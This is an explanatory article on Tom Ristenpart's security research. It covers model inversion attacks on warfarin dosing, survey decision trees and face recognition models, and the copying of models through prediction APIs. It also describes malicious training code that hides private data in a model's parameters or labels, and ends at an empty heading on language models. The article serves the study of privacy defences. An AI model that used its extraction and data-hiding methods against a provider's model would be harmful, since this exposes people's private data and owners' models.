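# Tom Ristenpart's research on model inversion, model stealing and technology-enabled abuse

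## Ristenpart's career and the prediction services he studied

Thomas (Tom) Ristenpart is a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto. He co-wrote some of the first studies of what people can learn from a machine learning model by querying it, and he also studies how people use phones, accounts and apps to abuse a current or former partner. He took his first two degrees at the University of California, Davis, and, as he recounts in *Brief Bio*, finished a doctorate in 2010 at UC San Diego, where he belonged to the Security and Cryptography Group. He then spent four and a half years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and moved to Cornell Tech in New York City in May 2015, according to the biography that accompanies his talk *For All Tomorrow's Survivors* (2026). He has worked in Toronto since January 2026 and is on leave from Cornell, according to his University of Toronto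 page. Three of his machine learning papers have won Test of Time awards, which honour research that has stayed influential for about a decade. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, gave its 2024 award to a 2014 study of drug dosing. ACM CCS, another large security conference, gave one of its 2025 awards to the 2015 paper on model inversion, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award*. The 2016 paper on model stealing won the USENIX award in August 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*.

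In all three papers, a hospital or survey company keeps its records private but lets outsiders use a model it trained on them. Ristenpart and his co-authors asked how much of the private data an outsider can infer from the model alone.

### Models and prediction services

A machine learning model, for present purposes, is a function: facts about a case go in and an answer comes out. Here is an invented one, for the daily dose of a blood-thinning drug:

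dose in mg = 9 − 0.05 × (age in years) − 1.5 × (copies of gene variant A)

Age and the number of copies are the model's features, or inputs. The numbers 9, 0.05 and 1.5 are its parameters. A training program sets the parameters using the records of past patients, whose correct doses doctors already know. It adjusts them until the formula's answers are as close as possible to the recorded doses. A neural network also has features and parameters, but it has far more parameters and a much more complicated formula.

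The dosing formula returns a quantity, but many commercial models pick from a fixed list of labels, such as "will repay" and "will default", or the names of the people a face recognition system covers. Such a model usually computes a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each label and picks the label with the highest value. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart noted in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015) that services commonly sent customers both the label and the confidence values. A query about a loan applicant might return "will repay, 0.87". Confidence values help customers judge how far to trust an answer, but the attacks of 2015 and 2016 exploited them.

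Around that time several companies began selling the whole process to people with no training in statistics. Amazon Web Services (2015) launched Amazon Machine Learning in April of that year, promising that any developer could build a model from historical data, get predictions from it, and pay only for use. A customer uploaded data and the company's software trained a model on it. The customer's programs could then send inputs and receive answers over the web through a connection called a prediction API (application programming interface). GeekWire reported that Amazon charged 10 cents per 1,000 predictions in a batch, or a hundredth of a cent for each live one.

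Some owners could also sell access to their models. BigML, a smaller company that specialised in this, had opened a gallery for such sales, described in its *World's First Marketplace for Predictive Models* (2012). Buyers of a "white box" model could inspect it and use it as their own, but could not resell it. Buyers of a "black box" model could get predictions from it but could not view or copy it. Researchers use the two terms in much the same way. White-box access means being able to download or inspect the model, and black-box access means being able only to send queries and see the answers.

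*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not let users download a trained model, and Google did not disclose which training method it used. Google and BigML let model owners charge other users for queries. The minimum charge per 1,000 queries was $0.50 on Google and between $0.10 and $5 on BigML, depending on the user's subscription. All four companies returned confidence values. BigML also supplied the range, average and spread of each feature in the training data. Customers need these statistics to make sense of a prediction, but the dosing study shows that attackers can use them too.

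Most of these products are gone. Google shut down its Prediction API in April 2018, Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)* reached its retirement date in August 2024, and Amazon no longer accepts new users for its service, according to Amazon Web Services' *What is Amazon Machine Learning*. But companies still hold models that customers pay to query. Ristenpart compared the older services with Claude and ChatGPT when he received the 2026 award.

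### The attacker as an ordinary customer

Security researchers call their assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do the threat model. In the 2015 and 2016 papers, the attacker is a customer who sends queries, reads the answers, and can choose each query based on earlier answers. If the owner has published a model as white-box, the attacker can download it, as any customer can. The attacker has no copy of the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues excluded dishonest service companies and customers who bypass a login or exploit a server bug because those dangers were already familiar, not because they thought them small.

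Fixing bugs and tightening passwords does nothing against someone who never breaks in, so any defence has to change what the answers contain, how the owner trains the model, or who may ask. Studying such attackers also continues Ristenpart's earlier work on cloud computing, which dealt with what one customer of a shared data centre can find out about another. That work won him two further awards from the same ACM conference, in 2019 and 2022.

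### The warfarin study

The first of the machine learning papers was about dosing models for the drug warfarin rather than a web service. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but it is hard to dose. The right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain a good part of the difference. Medical researchers had therefore built dozens of models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, weight and medical history, and they often published the models while keeping the patient records closed. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz, Ristenpart and colleagues asked whether such a model exposes patients' genes anyway.

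The attacker wants to know which variants of a gene a particular person carries. The attacker can run the model and knows the person's stable warfarin dose, along with either their age, race, height and weight or everything in their record except the two genes. The attacker also has published statistics on how common each value of each feature is and how large the model's errors usually are. The procedure, which the paper named model inversion, runs the model forwards once for every genetic possibility, checks how closely each predicted dose matches the real one, and weights each possibility by how common it is.

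To see how this works with the invented formula, suppose the target is 60 years old and takes 3.5 mg a day. Everyone has two copies of the gene, each either G or A. Suppose also that half the population is G/G, 40 percent is A/G and 10 percent is A/A, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg. The fit is then exp(−gap²/2), where the gap is the difference in mg between the model's dose and the real one.

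| Possibility | Share of population | Model's dose | Fit to 3.5 mg | Share × fit | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.50 | 6.0 mg | 0.04 | 0.022 | 6% |
| A/G | 0.40 | 4.5 mg | 0.61 | 0.243 | 69% |
| A/A | 0.10 | 3.0 mg | 0.88 | 0.088 | 25% |

Someone with no model would guess G/G, the commonest type. Someone who looked only at the dose would guess A/A, which fits best. Putting the two together gives A/G. If the attacker did not know the target's age either, the same sum would run over every possible age, each weighted by how common it is. In general the score for a candidate value *v* of the sensitive feature is

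$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{x:\,x_t = v} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

where the sum covers every complete record *x* that agrees with the known facts and has *v* in the sensitive place, *f(x)* is the model's answer for that record, *y* is the true dose, *π* is the probability of that true dose given the model's answer, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is how common each feature value is.

Multiplying the *p<sub>i</sub>* together treats the features as independent. In real populations they are not, but an attacker who has only separate statistics for each feature has no better-founded assumption to make, and under that assumption no other rule produces fewer expected mistakes. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged that the method can do badly when the features depend strongly on one another. It also fails on a model that discards most of its input. If a model checks only whether a number is above or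 below a threshold, its output reveals almost nothing about the number.

The team tested whether a real warfarin model leaks enough to matter, using records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. These records were already public in de-identified form, and stood in for the private data of other studies. The researchers trained a linear model, the same type as the invented formula, on 2,644 patients and kept 853 aside. Always guessing the most common type of VKORC1 is right 36 percent of the time. Model inversion was right for up to 58 percent of the training patients, about five points below a model that the researchers had trained directly on the records to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common type is right 75 percent of the time, and neither model inversion nor a model trained to predict that gene was more accurate.

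About three points of the 22-point gain for VKORC1 are a leak about the people who contributed their records. The attack was that much more accurate on the training patients than on the 853 patients left out of training, and the difference persisted, on average, over 100 different splits of the data. The other nineteen or so points would apply to anyone on warfarin whose dose and background an attacker knew, including people who refused to take part in the study. They arise because VKORC1 affects the dose, a medical fact that the model is meant to capture.

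### Protecting the genes and harming the patients

The paper then tested differential privacy, the best-known remedy. A randomised training procedure is differentially private if changing any one person's record alters the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. Smaller values of ε mean more noise and stronger protection. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 148 at ε = 5, and close to 500 million at ε = 20, where the guarantee is almost meaningless. Differential privacy limits the effect of including a person's record in the data, but it is not directly designed to stop anyone inferring a gene from a dose, so it was unclear whether it would help here.

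Fredrikson and colleagues tried two methods at five settings of ε from 0.25 to 100, with 100 private models at each setting. One method adds noise while fitting the linear model. The other builds a noisy artificial dataset that anyone can then train on. The attack on the noisy linear models did no better on training patients than on other patients when ε was 1 or less, and at ε = 1 it beat plain guessing on VKORC1 by only five points. From ε = 5 it again did better on training patients, and by ε = 20 the protection was mostly gone. The artificial datasets leaked more than the noisy linear models at every setting.

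The researchers then examined how the noise would affect patients, whereas privacy papers at the time usually reported only a simple accuracy score. They simulated a 90-day clinical trial modelled on a real one. Patients started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg, a dose from the ordinary genetic model, or a dose from a private version of that model. A published model of the body's response to warfarin predicted each patient's clotting time, and doses changed at simulated clinic visits as they would in practice. The researchers used the clotting times to estimate the risk of stroke, bleeding and death. At ε of 5 or less, the private models mostly did worse than the fixed dose, with the risk of death or another bad outcome reaching as much as 1.26 times the standard level. At ε of 20 or more, they could do better than the fixed dose but gave almost no privacy protection.

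So no setting of ε gave both privacy and safe dosing. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, lead author Matt Fredrikson described the goal as a real drop in the attacker's success without added harm to health. The result comes from a simulation and covers two methods from the early 2010s; the paper left open that later ones might do better. Any improvement is probably limited, at least against this attack, because the doctor and the attacker both rely on the link between gene and dose, and noise that hides it from one tends to hide it from the other. For such cases, the paper suggested restricting who gets the model.

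A narrower limitation of the inversion procedure is that it has to run the model for every possible value of the unknown input, which is easy with three gene types but infeasible with a photograph of about 10,000 pixels. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues pointed out that the procedure needs only black-box access, so it could in principle work against the commercial services. They then looked for attacks that could handle much larger inputs.

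### Public statements about AI

Ristenpart's public remarks on AI stay close to this research, and none of his statements found so far discusses wider AI risk or regulation. In August 2026 he told the University of Toronto that companies want to keep their models' parameters confidential while charging people to use the models, that stolen parameters might also reveal training data, and that making the interfaces more secure is still an unsolved problem. He mentioned on his old Wisconsin page that he had signed a letter from US academics calling for surveillance reform, but the letter was not about AI.

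## Inferring personal data from a model's answers

In model inversion, an attacker uses access to a model to infer sensitive inputs linked to a person or label, such as a survey answer or a face. It is easily confused with two other kinds of leak. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if the data came from a hospital. Shokri and colleagues built the first such attack on machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). A model can also memorise exact strings from its training data. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on data protection law, discusses this danger alongside inversion.

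*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of model inversion. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and works out the missing item, such as the warfarin patients' genes. In typical instance reconstruction, the attacker knows only a label, such as a name, and builds an input that the model would give that label. The 2015 paper by Fredrikson and colleagues contains one attack of each kind.

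### Survey answers from decision trees

A decision tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as "over 45?" and then "smokes?". Each person follows one path, and the model returns the most common label among people in the training data who followed the same path. When an owner published a tree on BigML as white-box, the download included the number of people in the training data on each path. Customers could calculate confidence values from these counts. Fredrikson and colleagues used the counts to infer a missing survey answer.

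Suppose the attacker knows everything about a target except one yes-or-no answer. For each possible answer *v*, the attacker looks at the training people on paths open to someone who answers *v*. The attacker works out what share of them are on paths that also fit the known facts about the target, and multiplies that share by how common *v* is:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} n_i\,\phi_i(v)}{\sum_{j} n_j\,\phi_j(v)} \times \Pr(v)$$

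Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people in the training data on path *i*, *φ<sub>i</sub>(v)* is 1 if someone who answers *v* could follow that path and 0 if not, and *S* is the set of paths that fit the known facts. The paper prints the same index range on both sums, which would make them cancel and leave only Pr(*v*). The sum in the numerator must therefore cover only the paths in *S*, and the one in the denominator the whole tree.

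In an invented example, 20 of 100 people surveyed answered "yes" to a question. Twenty people are on paths that require a "yes", 75 are on paths that require a "no", and five are on paths that never test the question. So 25 people are on paths that allow a "yes" and 80 are on paths that allow a "no". The target's known facts fit one "yes" path with ten people on it and one "no" path with four. "Yes" scores 10/25 × 0.2 = 0.08 and "no" scores 4/80 × 0.8 = 0.04. The attacker therefore guesses "yes", even though 80 of the 100 people answered "no".

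An attacker with only black-box access doesn't have these counts, so they use the warfarin procedure, but replace its typical dosing error with how often the model mistakes one label for another.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested both attacks on trees that BigML users had published. The underlying surveys were public, so the researchers could check every guess. One survey, by the news site FiveThirtyEight, asked people how they like their steak and about risky habits, including whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was part of the General Social Survey, a study of US residents. Its tree predicted how happy people were in their marriages, and the sensitive question there was whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the attacker finds.

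| Question | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (332 people) | White-box | 100% | 21.1% | 86.4% |
| | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% | 85.8% |
| | Always guess "no" | – | 0% | 82.9% |
| Pornography (16,127 people) | White-box | 100% | 0.7% | 80.3% |
| | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| | Always guess "no" | – | 0% | 82.0% |

In the infidelity survey, the white-box attack identified about 12 of the roughly 57 people who had admitted cheating and wrongly flagged nobody. The black-box attack identified as many but wrongly flagged about two others. The pornography result is much weaker. The white-box attack again flagged nobody wrongly, but it identified only about 20 of the roughly 3,000 people who had said "yes", and most of the black-box attack's "yes" guesses were wrong. That survey's accuracy figures, 80.3 percent for the attack and 82.0 percent for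 always guessing "no", probably describe different sets of people, because an attack that never wrongly guesses "yes" must be at least as accurate as always guessing "no".

The published trees used everyone's data for training, so they could not show whether taking part in the survey had put people at risk. The researchers therefore trained 100 new trees, each on a random half of the data, and attacked people in both halves. On the infidelity survey, they reported that white-box precision was on average 593 times higher for people in the training data, and recall 371 times higher. Ratios that large are possible only if the attack hardly ever succeeded on people outside it. The researchers also reported an advantage of up to 70 percent in precision and 20 percent in recall, which gives a better idea of its size. The cause is probably overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training data.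 If a path has only one or two people on it, publishing the count nearly amounts to publishing their answers.

### Faces from a name

A face recognition model takes in a photograph and returns a confidence value for each name it knows. The other attack in the 2015 paper runs this backwards, by searching for an image that the model confidently assigns to a chosen name. Since trying every possible image is infeasible, the attacker starts from a blank one and works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the confidence for the target's name. All the pixels then move a little in the helpful direction, and the process repeats:

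$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \lambda \nabla c(x), \qquad c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

In this formula, *x* is the current image, *f*<sub>name</sub>(*x*) is the model's confidence that it shows the target, ∇*c* measures how changing each pixel affects the cost *c*, and *λ* sets the step size. The search stops after 5,000 steps, or sooner if the image stops improving.

Fredrikson and colleagues used 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people, seven of each person for training and three for testing. They trained a softmax regression model with no hidden layers, a perceptron with one, and a stacked autoencoder with two. With white-box access, the attack took an average of 1.4 seconds on the softmax model, about 12 minutes on the autoencoder and about 21 minutes on the perceptron.

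To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare each one with five photographs. The workers had to pick the photograph of the same person or answer that none matched. For the softmax model, they were right 75 percent of the time overall, and they identified the target up to 87 percent of the time when he or she was among the photographs. Random guessing would give just under 20 percent. Reconstructions from the other two networks were blurrier, and workers did worse with them, though still at least twice as well as chance. Those two networks recognised faces more accurately, with error rates of 4.2 and 3.3 percent against 7.5 percent for softmax. The search may have been too crude for them, so the workers' lower scores don't show that these networks were safer.

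With only black-box access, an attacker has to estimate the effect of each pixel by changing it and querying again, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. The attack still recovered equally good images from the softmax model in about a minute, but the researchers estimated that recovering a single face from either of the other models would take 50 to 80 days. An attacker could avoid this delay by first copying the model and inverting the copy.

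### The 2015 defences

According to the paper's abstract, model owners could avoid "these kinds" of attack with "negligible degradation to utility". In one of the two small experiments behind this claim, the researchers rounded the softmax model's confidence values before returning them. When they rounded to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack did not produce a recognisable face, and when they rounded to the nearest 0.1, it produced no image at all. Rounding hides the tiny changes in confidence between queries that the attack depends on, but it does not stop someone who can download the model.

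The other experiment changed the position of the infidelity question in the decision tree. With the question at the top, the tree predicted steak preferences best, and the white-box attack was only 1 percent more accurate than always guessing "no". That is encouraging, but accuracy is a crude measure here, since even the successful attack on the published tree beat constant guessing by only 3.5 points. Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that they had not tested whether attackers could adapt to either defence.

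Rounding confidence values does not stop attacks that use only the model's labels. The 2015 black-box attack on trees was one such attack, and Mehnaz and colleagues later built a stronger one. Their attacker knows the correct label for a target, such as how happy the person said their marriage was, and queries the model once with each possible sensitive answer. If only one of those answers makes the model output the correct label, the attacker takes it as the true one. On a tree trained on 15,235 people from the General Social Survey, this rule applied to 2,387 of them and was right for 1,555. The attacker then trains a second model on these guesses and uses it to infer the answer for every target, including the people the rule had covered.

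This attack had much higher recall than the 2015 one on the same tree. But on a neural network trained on the same survey, it did not do significantly better overall than random guessing, and the 2015 attack guessed "yes" only six times and was wrong five times. Mehnaz and colleagues also found that inversion worked better on some groups than on others, for example by gender or race, so a low average success rate can hide a higher risk to some people.

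Membership inference also works when a model's confidence values are rounded. In one test by Shokri and colleagues on shopping records, the attack was 92 percent accurate with full confidence values, 89 percent with values rounded to one decimal place, and 66 percent with labels alone.

### Is the attacker really recovering private data?

Shokri and colleagues argued that the face attack, which does not recover a photograph, produces an average of the features typical of a class. The average looks like a particular person, they argued, only because each class in the 2015 experiment was one person. They ran the same kind of inversion on a network that sorts pictures into ten types of object, including airplanes, dogs and trucks. None of the ten resulting images was recognisable, and the best vaguely resembled an average of their class.

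In a later paper, from 2017, Ristenpart and his co-authors described the attack similarly, as constructing "a representative" of a class, which is a recognisable face when the class is a single person. The attack therefore threatens models that have one class per person, as face recognition models usually do, but reveals little about anyone in a model whose classes mix many people. For someone in a face recognition system, it may not matter much whether the attack produces an average or a photograph if strangers can pick them out of a line-up either way.

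A different objection to attribute inference is that the attacker may only be learning general patterns in the population. If people with a certain age, income and taste in steak tend to cheat, a good model will reflect that, and an attacker can use the pattern to guess about people who never took the survey. The warfarin attack relied mostly on such patterns. *Algorithms that Remember* defines inversion as recovering data about people in the training set, which would exclude guesses about anyone else. The decision tree experiment addresses the objection, because a general pattern would have worked about equally well on both halves of the data.

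Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the objection more systematically by comparing attacks with imputation, which fills in the missing answer from general statistics without using the model. In one experiment on Texas hospital records, they took the 100 patients that each method rated most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 other records from the same population, 62 percent of these predictions were correct for imputation, 60 percent for the best black-box attack and 64 percent for the best white-box attack. With only 50 other records, the figures were 24, 33 and 50 percent. The model was therefore most useful to an attacker who knew little about the population.

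Most of what the white-box attack revealed was still about the population. Jayaraman and Evans found that it identified an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. When they removed those patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of the 39. Differential privacy at ε = 1 did not help either, since it leaves general patterns in place. Jayaraman and Evans still count this as a privacy risk, because a person whose ethnicity or illness becomes easier to guess is harmed whether or not their record was in the data.

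Their results do not overturn the 2015 finding on decision trees. They tested neural networks rather than trees with published path counts, and they replaced the 2015 black-box attack with a later one that had outperformed it. But the evidence that inversion exposes survey respondents in particular still rests mainly on small or overfitted trees and unusually detailed white-box downloads.

### Models that store their training data

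None of these attacks extracts whole records, but Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that a model can store them if someone tampers with the training code. In their scenario, a hospital or company trains a model on private data using code from a dishonest supplier. The supplier never sees the data and cannot communicate with the training computer, but later gets access to the finished model.

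A supplier who can download the model can read the data out of its parameters. For example, the code can overwrite the least significant digits of each parameter with training data, because those digits hardly affect the model's answers. One text classifier made with a white-box method leaked 70 percent of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

In the black-box version, the malicious code adds meaningless images to the training data and sets their labels to encode the private data in binary. The supplier can generate the same images again, send them to the finished model and read the private data from the labels it returns. Using 170,000 of these images, the team hid 17 faces in a model that only classified faces as male or female, so each answer carried a single bit. The model's accuracy on its real task fell by half a percentage point.

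This threat differs from inversion, and it requires training code written to hide data in the model. It shows how much spare capacity a model can have, and that good accuracy is no evidence that a model stores only what its task requires. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov advised data owners to demand to see the training code they use. They also called for a "principle of least privilege", under which a model would capture only what its task requires, but left open how to define or enforce it. Even a model that met this standard could leak patients' genetic information in the warfarin case.

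### Inversion and its defences in 2025 and 2026

Changing pixels one step at a time works poorly on deep networks, because many images that look like static can get a high confidence value. Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm restricted the search to realistic images in *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019). They used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a plausible picture, and searched over the numbers instead of the pixels. Most later attacks on face recognition use the same method with better generators, trained on public photographs. By 2025 researchers were reporting success rates above 90 percent.

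Those rates depend on how researchers decide that a reconstruction has succeeded. They usually use another classifier, trained to recognise the same people. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that this classifier often accepts images that look nothing like the target. In one test, it matched 89 percent of reconstructions to the target even though they had failed to capture the person's appearance, compared with fewer than 1 percent of ordinary photographs of strangers. The attack had found patterns that mislead classifiers in general. They found high rates of false success across 27 attack setups and proposed replacing the classifier with AI models that can describe and compare images.

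Tests of the defences have erred in the opposite direction, by understating leakage. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, took a standard attack, replaced the quantity it minimises and made its steps ten times larger. On one set of celebrity faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against one defence, which weakens the signal that guides the search, the success rate rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. The original attack had been getting stuck, and researchers had mistaken this for privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in their own defences 11 years earlier.

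Smith and colleagues also used classifiers to judge success, so some of their successes may be false in the way Ho and colleagues described. They checked with a second classifier, trained to rely more on features that people can see. For one model, it recognised the target in 90 percent of the reconstructions, while the usual classifier did so in only 43 percent of the same images. The published success rates can thus be too high or too low, and a low rate is weak evidence that a defence works. These attackers also have white-box access and a large collection of similar photographs, which is more than an ordinary customer of a prediction API would have.

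A defence may make a model easier to fool as well as less accurate. Torp and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that, for three common defences, the models that leaked less were easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. They attribute this to the models relying less on features visible to people, which leaves less of a face to recover, and more on faint patterns that an attacker can easily disturb. Smith and colleagues found that the relationship held for a wider range of defences once they had strengthened the attack. It is still unclear whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off. Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that it often reduces accuracy.

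Cryptography can give firmer protection to face login systems. These systems often store an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a user's photograph, and compare it with a new one at each login. Anyone who steals the stored embeddings can turn them back into faces, with reported success rates above 90 percent. Ordinary password hashing doesn't work here because two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic tool meant to solve this problem by giving the same scrambled output for any two inputs that are close enough.

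Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, attacked the existing fuzzy extractors for such embeddings and recovered faces more than 60 percent of the time. They then designed a new extractor and proved it secure against any attack strategy, provided the embeddings are hard enough to guess. Their design protects a stolen login database but does not cover the 2015 setting, in which a classifier must return a useful name and confidence value to every customer who queries it.

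## Copying a model through its prediction interface

Customers who query a model can also use its answers to build a copy that behaves the same or nearly so. This is model stealing, which Tramèr and colleagues called model extraction. The attacker only sends queries and never sees the file of parameters, unlike someone who breaks into a server and downloads it. Training one model on the answers of another, usually a larger one, is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes, but distillation is a form of model stealing when a customer does it to someone else's model without permission.

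Tramèr and colleagues gave three reasons someone might steal a model. The first is to avoid fees. A customer who needs many predictions can pay for enough queries to copy the model, then run the copy for free. The second is to learn about the training data, because inversion and similar attacks often work better with white-box access, which a copy approximates. The third is to evade a spam or fraud filter. Such filters depend partly on secrecy, and someone with a copy can study what the filter lets through without alerting its owner.

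### Solving for the parameters

The simplest target is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions that every service in the 2016 study offered. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a fixed offset, and squeezes the total into a confidence value between 0 and 1. With two features, the formula is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

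The attacker knows this formula but not the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> or the offset *b*. Since the squeezing step is the same in every such model, the attacker can undo it. A confidence value *p* corresponds to a total of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each answer gives a simple equation in the three unknowns. In this invented case, three queries are enough:

| Query (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Confidence returned | Total before squeezing | What it reveals |
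|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*<sub>2</sub> = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has the whole model. For the input (1, 1), the copy gives a total of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.8176, exactly as the original would.

Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries, however many records the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues trained models of this kind on public and artificial datasets and copied them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

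Models with more than two labels, or with hidden layers, produce equations that have no direct solution. The attacker guesses the parameters and keeps adjusting them until the copy's confidence values match the ones the service returned. This is ordinary model training, except that the target's outputs replace real data. For one small neural network in the study, which had 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries (five per parameter) produced a copy that agreed with it on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. With a tenth as many queries, the copy agreed on 98 percent of realistic inputs and 94 percent of random ones.

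Stealing the parameters of a kernel logistic regression model, an unusual type, also exposes training data directly. The model compares each new input with a set of stored training examples, so the attacker has to solve for those examples too. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits and recovered recognisable versions of them. They also attacked a model that stored all 1,257 training images, but solved for only ten and got something closer to an average of each digit. None of the commercial services offered this type of model at the time.

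### Using confidence values to map a decision tree

Equation-solving doesn't work on decision trees, because a tree's confidence values jump from one path to the next instead of changing smoothly. But all inputs that follow the same path get the same label and the same confidence value, often a number such as 0.87352 that few other paths share. The attacker can use that number to identify the path. If changing only the applicant's age from 30 to 60 changes the number, the tree must test age against a threshold in that range, which the attacker can find by repeatedly halving the range. Doing this for each feature reveals all the tests on the path and suggests new inputs that will follow other paths.

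BigML made this easier by accepting queries with blank features. The tree stopped at the first test it could not carry out and returned the answer stored there, so an attacker could start with an empty query and map the tree from the top down. Tramèr and colleagues tried both methods on eight trees that BigML users had published. With blanks allowed, their copies matched the originals on at least 99.6 percent of inputs for every tree. Without blanks, their copy of the steak survey tree, which had 193 endpoints but only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence value, matched only 92 percent of test inputs.

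### Live tests on BigML and Amazon

The researchers then attacked the real services, using only models they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML, they trained a decision tree on German credit records and put it up for sale as a black box. From a second account, they recovered an exact description of the tree with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. On Amazon, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

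Amazon normally transformed a customer's inputs before giving them to the model and only partly documented how. The team worked out the transformation from the model's answers, then spent 15 cents copying a model that predicted people's income. They told the affected companies what they had found in February 2016. The tests showed that models could be copied through these services, but not that anyone else had done so.

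### Copying a face model and then inverting it

The 2015 face attack adjusts an image until a model assigns it a chosen name with high confidence. With only black-box access, the attack needed about 20,600 queries per person, so recovering the faces of all 40 people in the dataset would take about 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues copied the softmax face model with 41,216 queries and then ran the white-box attack on the copy. The recovered faces looked the same as those from the original model.

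Copying the model first is more efficient only for an attacker who wants several faces. It uses fewer queries from the third face onwards, but solving for the model's 412,160 parameters took ten hours, while recovering one face directly over a network took 24 minutes. On those figures, copying becomes faster at around 27 faces. Its clear advantage is secrecy, because the attacker can send all the queries in one batch before choosing a target, and the owner can't see the inversion that follows.

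### Hiding or rounding the confidence values

Returning only labels is the obvious defence, and it stops the equation-solving attack, so the researchers tried retraining instead. In the most effective version for most models, the attacker trains a rough copy on a first batch of labels, finds inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, queries the service on them, and trains again. The table compares the average number of queries needed with and without confidence values.

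| Model | With confidence values | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two labels | 41 queries, full agreement | 827 queries, over 99% agreement |
| Softmax regression, several labels | 260 queries, full agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.2% agreement on test inputs and 98.2% on random ones |

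Hiding the confidence values means an attacker needs up to 100 times as many queries, but it doesn't make copying impossible. Whether that deters an attacker depends on the motive. At Google's minimum charge, 108,200 queries would cost about $54 instead of less than $3. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that stealing a neural network this way would save money compared with paying for predictions, but someone trying to defeat a fraud filter might be willing to pay $54. The researchers did not test label-only attacks on decision trees, where they expected retraining to work badly.

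Rounding confidence scores is a compromise for customers who need them in some form. Rounding to four or five decimal places didn't affect attacks on softmax models, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding to three or four places made most classification trees harder to copy, because more paths then shared the same value. The 2015 paper blocked the face attack by rounding to the nearest 0.05, which is coarser than any setting in these tests, so the two results don't conflict.

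Differential privacy in its usual form limits what a model reveals about any one training record, but it is not designed to keep the model itself secret. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero, which is perfectly private but produces a model anyone can steal. They suggested applying the same idea to the parameters, so that answers would not distinguish between two very similar models, but left open how to do this and how much it would reduce accuracy. They also suspected that combining the predictions of many models would make copying harder, but did not test this.

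### What researchers have recovered from language models

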